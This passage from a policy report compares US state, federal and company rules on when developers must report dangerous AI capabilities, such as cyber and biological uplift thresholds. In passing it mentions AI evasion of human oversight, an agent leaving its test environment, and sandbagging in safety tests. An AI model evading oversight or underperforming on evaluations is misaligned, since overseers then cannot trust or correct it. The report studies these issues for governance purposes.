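The main difference is when that deadline starts and how long it lasts. A developer in New York has 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it cannot delay the deadline by postponing a formal conclusion. The developer also has less control over the schedule for internal-use summaries, because the state office must agree to any alternative to the three-month cycle.

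The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists further differences in scope. The RAISE Act exempts universities and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also requires large developers to register, but the registration covers owners and contacts, not what the models can do.

Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is meant to override.

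### Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It selects models by cyber capability alone, with no compute or revenue test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments and agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the score or other result at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were the lead bodies.

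The order gives the final decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and others. It first requires the agencies to determine the threshold for designation, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, so the decision could cover the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. It probably covers both, because the order names no other official to designate individual models.

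A developer can estimate whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations, but it has to ask the government whether its model will pass a classified test, because public information is not enough to work that out. The order calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

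If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The government and the developer can choose these partners together. The 30 days count back from the partners' access, and public release may come later. If a developer planned to give banks access on 1 October and the public access on 1 November, the government's access could start as early as 1 September. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer only a week and still comply with the order.

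Under this framework, the government learns about a capability mainly by testing the model. A developer that discovers the exploit-writing ability has no duty to report it, ask for a designation or provide access. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system. Its threshold also does not cover other dangers, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even though the federal, California and New York rules with a compute threshold all mention biological weapons.

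The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also said that storing sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

### What is known of the unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by the beginning of August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet, or whether companies were telling the government about new breakthroughs. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place.

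In the one acknowledged use of the framework, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review. He called the process "productive" but did not say whether Astra became a covered frontier model, how long the government had access, or what it found.

The US government has also applied stronger pressure alongside the voluntary framework. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Congressional Research Service says the case involved advanced cyber capabilities and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. Fear of a suspension might lead a developer to cooperate, or it might make the developer more reluctant to show officials a capability that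 could provoke one.

### A bill that would make capabilities reportable

The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, goes furthest towards a duty to report capabilities. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Despite its title, the bill covers more than incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to send the Secretary of Commerce a detailed report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred.

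Reportable activity includes capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure. The bill includes discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A developer whose model wrote a working exploit for widely used server software would therefore have a strong reason to report it within a week, even if the model had not been released or used in an attack. The bill would treat capabilities that help people acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons similarly.

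The provision on AI research covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. It applies only if the developer also knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Testers normally give a model a task, and companies that use models for research give them instructions. Read literally, "unprompted" would therefore exclude the most likely evidence of this capability, however strong.

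The bill also covers attempts to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, and near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming serious. It exempts evasive behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. The provisions on cyber and weapons capabilities contain no such exemption, so a test result showing one of those capabilities can trigger a report.

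Two drafting problems remain. First, the seven-day deadline starts when an activity "has occurred", which suits a theft better than a capability, because a model may have been able to write exploits for weeks before anybody tested it. In practice, the deadline probably runs from when the developer learns of the capability. Second, the duty applies only to "covered models", which the Secretary would designate under capability or other thresholds set by regulation within 180 days. If each new model needed its own designation, a developer could discover a dangerous capability before the duty applied to the model. The regulations could avoid this by covering every model that meets a stated test.

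The bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. It would also generally bar governments from using a submitted report to regulate or penalise the developer, which would give companies less reason to hide a discovery. Governments could still act to prevent a risk or to enforce the reporting duty itself.

H.R. 9477 went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records no later action.

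### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set obligations according to compute and money, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes it as setting them according to what a system can do. A frontier model is again one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would be "large" if, over three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier would start at revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. A laboratory that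 spent $2 billion but had almost no revenue would not count as large, whatever its model could do.

The bill uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four triggers, theft of weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four then require no harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report its July break-in as a loss of control within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had happened. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer might dispute whether it had to report an agent that briefly left its test environment and did nothing harmful.

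A dangerous capability that has caused no incident would still not start the 72-hour deadline. The government could learn about it in other ways:

- The developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deployed the model. If it redacted the report, it would have to send the Commerce Department the full version, which California does not require.
- It could delay publication if it gave partners confidential access for security reasons, but the Commerce Department would have to receive the report by the time that access began.
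- A large developer would also have to summarise its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- A very large developer would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would report to the government at least every six months. Trahan's office adds that an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

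The exploit writer fits this bill's definition of catastrophic risk better than California's. The FRONTIER Act adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons for which a model's assistance counts, provided the assistance is not publicly available. A model that gave a human attacker an unknown exploit could qualify even if the human directed the attack. The harm would still have to reach the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

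The bill would override state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. In September it was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

Anthropic has proposed its own bill to lawmakers, CNA reported on 16 October 2026, citing Politico. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

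These figures set the threshold for blocking a model, and the threshold for reporting could be lower. As reported, however, the draft would require independent evaluators to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and only if they determine that a model poses an "imminent enumerated risk". An evaluator who saw the exploit writer succeed in a test would therefore have this duty only if they judged that harm was imminent. The draft would also require developers to test their models and be transparent about the findings, but the press account does not specify when they would have to disclose a particular capability.

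Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Congress had not passed an AI law when the draft became public and was out of session until after the November elections.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require top AI companies to report incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A U.S. Senate (2026) bill on Senator Mark Warner's website reuses language from Executive Order 14110 to define a frontier model as one that shows, or could show after modification, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Unlike the 2023 order, the bill's definition has no compute figure to fall back on,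 so whoever applied it would need a way to measure both performance and risk.

The table gives the latest reported status of each main rule and proposal.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger for a report | Capability found only in a test | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reportable with red-team results | Binding | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
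| California SB 53 | Release of a frontier model, assessment of risk from internal use, or critical safety incident | No report due on discovery; may appear in later summaries | Binding | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same events as SB 53, with an earlier incident deadline | Same as SB 53 | Binding | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; developers may offer access to models above a classified cyber threshold | No duty to report | Voluntary | Framework complete by early August 2026; unpublished in September |
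| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | Specified capabilities, behaviour, incidents and near misses | Reportable within seven days if serious enough | Binding if enacted | Referred to committee 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Release, assessment of risk from internal use, critical safety incident, or outside assessment | No 72-hour report from the developer; may appear in other reports | Binding if enacted | In committee in September 2026 |
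| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator's finding of an "imminent enumerated risk" | Evaluator reports it only if the risk is imminent | Binding if enacted | Draft shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |

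## What happens when the definition is vague?

Most of the rules and promises described so far leave the developer to decide whether a capability counts, often by interpreting words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "serious". Vague wording can lead to too few reports, too many, or reports that officials cannot compare.

### How vague wording distorts reports

Readers can disagree in good faith about what a vague threshold means. In February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as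 efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up only the algorithmic progress, and even if it doubled that pace, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27. A company could therefore have passed the threshold on one reading while still being far short of it on the other. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

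When a definition has two defensible readings, a developer has a reason to prefer the one that requires no report, because reporting a capability may lead to delay, bad publicity or government restrictions. That preference can decide the matter even if the developer is honest, especially if the same company writes and applies the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the decision that a model has reached a threshold reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Judgement is useful if, for example, a test turns out to be faulty, but it also means that an outsider with every test score could not work out what the decision should have been.

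SB 53 may make the problem of vague definitions worse, because it lets California enforce a large developer's own framework. An exact threshold makes a breach easier to prove, so a vague threshold is safer for the company.

A vague definition can also lead companies to report too much. If a company could face a heavy penalty for missing a report but few consequences for filing an unnecessary one, a cautious lawyer will advise it to report everything, even if officials then receive many false alarms.

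In other circumstances the same lawyer might advise silence, because a report is also a record of what the company knew. CNA notes that if an AI system committed a crime on its own, federal prosecutors could argue that its developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed it. An early report headed "possible dangerous capability" would be useful evidence for them. A vague duty to report lets the company stay silent and argue that no report was due, which would be harder to do under a clear duty. This effect is the hardest to document because unsent reports leave no public trace.

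A vague definition also makes it hard for officials to compare the reports they do receive. Two developers might both report a "significant cyber capability", one because its model solved contest puzzles and the other because its model took over a simulated company network. These reports would do little to help officials tell whether a particular capability was spreading between companies.

### What Pistillo and Stix found

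Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, closely read the rules and promises that existed in late 2024. These were law and official guidance (mainly Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act), voluntary codes backed by governments, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did this partly to prepare for their own reporting proposal, and they did not count the reports that developers sent.

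The reviewed texts did not fully specify what developers should report or when. Canada's voluntary code, for example, called for developers to publish "sufficient information" on capabilities but did not define what was sufficient. The G7's Hiroshima code recommended sharing information on dangerous capabilities without making clear whether developers should do so on discovery or at deployment.

Where the texts did settle the timing, Pistillo and Stix thought the information would arrive too late to act on. Companies mostly disclosed capabilities in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and safeguards, which came out on release day or later. OpenAI made GPT-4o available on 14 May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August, 86 days later. Pistillo and Stix also found no uniform thresholds. Companies defined their own levels of concern, and some had no framework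 at all.

Two years later, some of these findings hold more than others. Rules on timing have improved the most, at least on paper. The EU's two-week deadline now applies, and California and New York have set deadlines for incidents. But these deadlines start from a compute estimate or an incident. When a developer discovers a capability in a test, the time allowed for reporting it is nearly as undefined as it was in 2024.

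Rules still don't specify in enough detail what reports must contain. US federal law now requires less reporting than it once did, because no binding rule has replaced the duty to report red-team results under Executive Order 14110.

The EU's notice can be due even before training starts, although it need not describe what the model can do. This partly answers Pistillo and Stix's objection that notice came too late because providers had two weeks after they discovered a high-impact capability. Some developers have also disclosed capabilities earlier than required. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement was voluntary, so another developer in the same position could have waited.

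The finding about uniform thresholds is the least outdated. The companies have rewritten their frameworks since 2024, but they still set their thresholds at different levels.

### How developers word their thresholds

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but the wording of the thresholds varies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exact language used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and classifies their cyber thresholds by type. OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. One model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's cyber threshold.

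A threshold for dangerous help needs at least four parts: who gets the help, what they could have done without the model, how much the model adds, and how bad the result could be. The table separates these parts in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework as Anterola and colleagues quote it. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

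| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Degree of help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance in creating known threats | More frequent terror attacks with known agents |
| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | Unstated | "Significantly help" to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
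| Biology and chemistry: Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Unstated in the threshold itself | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biology and chemistry: OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Unstated | Enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle | Potentially millions of deaths |
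| Biology and chemistry: Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a scarce world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Unstated | Unstated | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | A larger volume of attacks |
| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | No human, or one who gives only a high-level goal | Unstated | Zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | Possible catastrophe caused by a single actor |
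| Cyber: Google DeepMind, level 1 | Unstated | The same attacks without generative AI | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the actor in their lower biological thresholds by skill, while Google DeepMind uses resources, although the three thresholds look alike and Anterola and colleagues consider them the easiest to harmonise. A biologist with a doctorate and no money is a low-resource actor but not a novice, so help that only such a person could use would count towards Google DeepMind's threshold but not the other two.

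The baseline matters just as much. A new model might help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did but only slightly more than a model anyone can already download. Such a model could reach OpenAI's biological threshold, while a company that compares each new model with existing AI might see almost no increase in risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most frameworks use existing AI as the baseline, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, because each model adds only a little to the one before. It also finds that many frameworks do not specify whether the user is a beginner or an expert. A company that tests only with beginners may underestimate what an expert could do.

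The companies also define severe harm differently. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic focuses on harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California law and the EU's Code of Practice. A company can therefore use one definition of serious harm for its safeguards and another for its legal reports.

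The exploit writer would probably reach OpenAI's High level, which covers automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It would reach Critical only if it could do the same for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI does not specify how many. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much additional harm the model could cause. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version mentioned the risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

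Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, so a second model with the same ability might not qualify. xAI's 2025 framework limited its deployed system to answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This limit tests safeguards, and a model could easily pass while still having the underlying knowledge.

Anterola and colleagues describe a case from April 2026 in which the wording made a practical difference. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues think Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's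 definition of High, but its results triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

Each model had only ten attempts, so the gap between their scores may partly reflect chance. Anthropic may also have taken precautions despite having no cyber threshold, because it describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety. Still, if a government had asked both companies to report any model that crossed a cyber threshold in their own frameworks, it would have heard only about the lower-scoring model.

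These thresholds are hard to translate into a common unit. Anterola and colleagues tried to express them as expected annual harm, but they could produce only a rough estimate for cyberattacks and found too little evidence to support a number for biology. An underlying reason, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a review by an international group of experts, is that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its likely effect in the world, so the level of risk that a company accepts is only implicit in what it does next.

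### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

OpenAI has sometimes placed a model in its High category without concluding that it belongs there. In 2025 it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the biological threshold, but treated it as High anyway. It then took a similar approach to cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in a hacking contest exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). The company began planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that upcoming features for its Codex coding model would bring the first High rating for cyber (The Decoder, *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex,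 released in February, again described the classification as a precaution.

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or tools. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, and waiting for proof that it has one could leave the company without safeguards on release day. Other developers have had the same difficulty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several announced early warnings, or could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

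A precautionary label, though, gives a government little information. In April 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and it also classified the model as High in cyber after test results that Anterola and colleagues consider a clear crossing. An official who saw only the word "High" could not tell a demonstrated ability from one the company had failed to rule out. And if a developer labels every new model High to be safe, the label will not change when a model does cross the threshold.

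OpenAI's reporting was more informative at the next level up, Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September it said in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold, so readers could see that its confidence had changed. OpenAI probably took this care because a precautionary Critical label restricts it far more than a precautionary High label. Critical status requires safeguards during development as well as at release, and the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

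Even then, OpenAI's wording of the threshold varied. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" developed "without human intervention". In its September announcement, OpenAI summarised the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That version is slightly easier to meet, since it omits the severity levels and a person could still guide some of the steps. OpenAI may simply have been writing for a general audience, but a reporting rule would have to specify which version counts. The framework's wording may soon change anyway, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

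### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's judgment, in the same document, that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Whether these statements are consistent depends on the version of CB-2. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card. The table compares the April wording, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, with the July version of the policy.

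| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Baseline | Unstated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Degree of help | "Significantly help" | Do the work, from design to deployment, for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
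| Harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model that can "significantly uplift" capable attackers comes close to meeting the April wording, provided that the weapons in question are dangerous enough. Under the later wording, even large uplift is not sufficient unless the model can replace a scarce expert. The revision therefore raised the degree of help required to reach the threshold, but lowered the level of harm required. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, Anthropic called it a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description is generous given how many parts of the definition changed, although it may well match what Anthropic had meant all along.

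Anthropic had explained the problem before it applied the new wording to Mythos 5. In its April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help if the old wording was read literally, and that this reading did not match the risks it cared about. It said it would probably revise the wording. A threshold that many existing models have passed gives officials little warning, so Anthropic had reason to change it. But it made the change shortly before deciding whether a powerful new model had passed the threshold. The published record does not show whether the forthcoming model influenced the revision, and outsiders cannot check.

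The judgement matters for reporting because, if a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations. An official who asked only whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would have been told no. The public learned the more useful fact, that the model could give capable attackers significant help, because Anthropic chose to publish it. A rule requiring developers to report who a model could help, and how much, would have covered that fact under either version of CB-2.

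Thresholds change in other frameworks too. Stelling and colleagues quote G42's promise to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the existing one. This is a sensible way to plan the next set of safeguards, but reports from different years may then use the same name for different levels of capability.

Anthropic made its reporting depend less on the definition of its automated AI research threshold by promising to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report for Opus 4.6 as promised. Deciding whether a model is "clearly" more capable than another also takes judgement,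 but it is easier than deciding whether a model could transform AI research.

### Two older reporting duties

Regulators in other fields have worked with vague triggers for decades. Under Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The Act does not define "substantial risk". This duty is more like a rule on AI capabilities than most reporting duties are, because a laboratory result can trigger it before anyone is harmed.

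By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding back results, so it set up a compliance audit programme. Companies searched their files and handed over thousands of old studies in return for fixed penalties, with a cap on each company's total.

The programme is good evidence that a vague duty can leave a great deal of information unreported for years, even when there are penalties for breaking it. It is weaker evidence that the vague wording was the cause, since some companies may have overlooked the duty and others may have understood it and chosen not to report. The EPA had also probably missed fewer real risks than the number of studies suggests. A company that had reached its maximum penalty could submit more studies at no extra cost, so it had good reason to include doubtful ones.

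"Substantial risk" would probably cause more disagreement in AI than it did in chemistry. A toxicology study has a date and a result and often follows a standard method, while the evidence for an AI capability depends on how hard the testers tried to bring it out. But the disagreements might be easier to resolve. The EPA had to deal with a whole industry and its thousands of products, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and a regulator could discuss doubtful cases with each of them.

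The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rule on cyber incidents shows the opposite problem. Since December 2023, American public companies have had to disclose material incidents, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Some companies disclosed incidents without having decided whether they were material. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft used the SEC form's new section for material incidents to report that state-backed hackers had read some of its executives' email. Microsoft said that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to materially affect its finances. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to put such voluntary disclosures in a different section of the form, so that investors could distinguish them from incidents that companies had found to be material.

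This closely resembles OpenAI's precautionary "High". In both cases, a cautious company used a label meant for confirmed findings without having confirmed anything, so readers learned less from the label. The SEC's simple remedy was to give uncertain cases a separate place, which would work for AI too.

In other respects, the SEC's materiality standard is easier to apply. American courts have interpreted materiality for half a century, so a company's lawyers can look up how judges decided similar cases, while no court has decided what counts as "significant" help with a biological weapon. An incident also happens on a particular date, and investors can eventually see what it cost. With AI capabilities, if safeguards work, nobody may ever observe the harm that a report warned about.

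### The case for vague definitions

Some respected scholars defend vagueness. In the classic analysis, *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content courts or officials set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide the answer in advance, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because everyone has to work it out each time. Kaplow concluded that a rule is worth the extra initial work when the same kind of case comes up often, and that a standard is better when cases are rare and varied.

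On this reasoning, a broad standard suits frontier AI well. Only a few companies release frontier models, the models change quickly, and nobody can list all their dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe.

Defenders of standards add that exact rules are easier to game. If a report were due when a model scored 60% on a certain test, a developer could stop at 59%, or run the test with poor tools. The model itself might also perform worse in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists this ability, called "sandbagging", among those it is studying. A duty to report "serious" cyber capabilities would be harder to evade in these ways, at least if somebody enforced it.

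The defence of a vague standard depends on someone other than the reporting company deciding what the standard required and explaining why, as courts have done for materiality. With AI capabilities, the developer usually makes the final decision itself. No one publishes rulings that other developers could learn from, so the standard stays vague. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It says one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that third parties should probably judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

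There must also be time to correct mistakes. If a court decides years later that a company should have told its investors about a break-in, the investors can still recover some of their money. But if a developer wrongly decides not to report the exploit writer before release, the owners of the server software lose months in which they could have patched it, and a later ruling cannot undo that loss.

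Kaplow's argument about frequency also favours standards less than it first appears to. Models differ, but the same questions come up for each one: whether to compare it with the tools of 2021 or today's, whether the person it helps is a novice or an expert, and how many deaths count as severe. Regulators could answer these once for all developers and still leave open which tests a developer should run. A broad phrase such as "serious cyber capability" may catch a danger that nobody foresaw, but leaving the baseline unstated makes the definition no more adaptable. It also makes the definition easier to game, because each company can choose the comparison that suits it.

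## How can a capability threshold be made precise?

A capability threshold is precise if two competent testers, working separately on the same model, would usually agree on whether the model has crossed it. "Significantly helps with cyberattacks" is not precise because it doesn't specify the task, the user or the amount of help.

### The parts of an operational definition

An operational definition replaces a phrase like "significantly helps with cyberattacks" with a test and a pass mark. The table divides such a definition into eight parts and fills them in for that phrase. The example uses "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 attacked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. The choices in the right-hand column are only illustrative.

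| Part | What the drafter must decide | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task and harm | What the model does, and which harm the task represents | Takes over an unfamiliar simulated network of this difficulty, which represents break-ins at small companies |
| Actor | Who uses the model, and with what skills | Someone with no hacking experience, who supplies a goal and network access but no technical advice |
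| Baseline | What the actor could do without the model | The same person with a search engine and the AI models on public sale on 1 January 2026 |
| Success rate | How often the attack must work | In at least half of attempts, and at least twice as often as at baseline |
| Tools and elicitation budget | What testers give the model, and how hard they try | Standard hacking software, the developer's best agent tools, and 100 million tokens per attempt |
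| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters are on | Off |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a success | Full takeover of the network; testers count exploiting a fault in the test software as a failure but disclose it |
| Standard of evidence | How sure testers must be | At least ten attempts, and a stated rule for handling chance |

The resulting definition is much longer than the original phrase, but a developer can test whether its model meets it. Some choices in the definition also make testing cheaper. For example, because the imagined user contributes no skill, testers can run the model alone and treat the result as what such a user could achieve.

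The task should resemble the harm, but simulations are usually easier than reality. The institute's simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. A drafter could require a harder task, such as Meta's scenario of a fully patched network protected by the best available security. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that focusing on such spectacular attacks can mean overlooking ordinary techniques that AI makes cheaper much sooner.

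A good definition of the actor sets both a minimum and a maximum level of skill. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Their biology novices had completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but not a major or minor in the life sciences. The minimum excludes people who might be unable to use good advice, and the maximum excludes people who might not need it.

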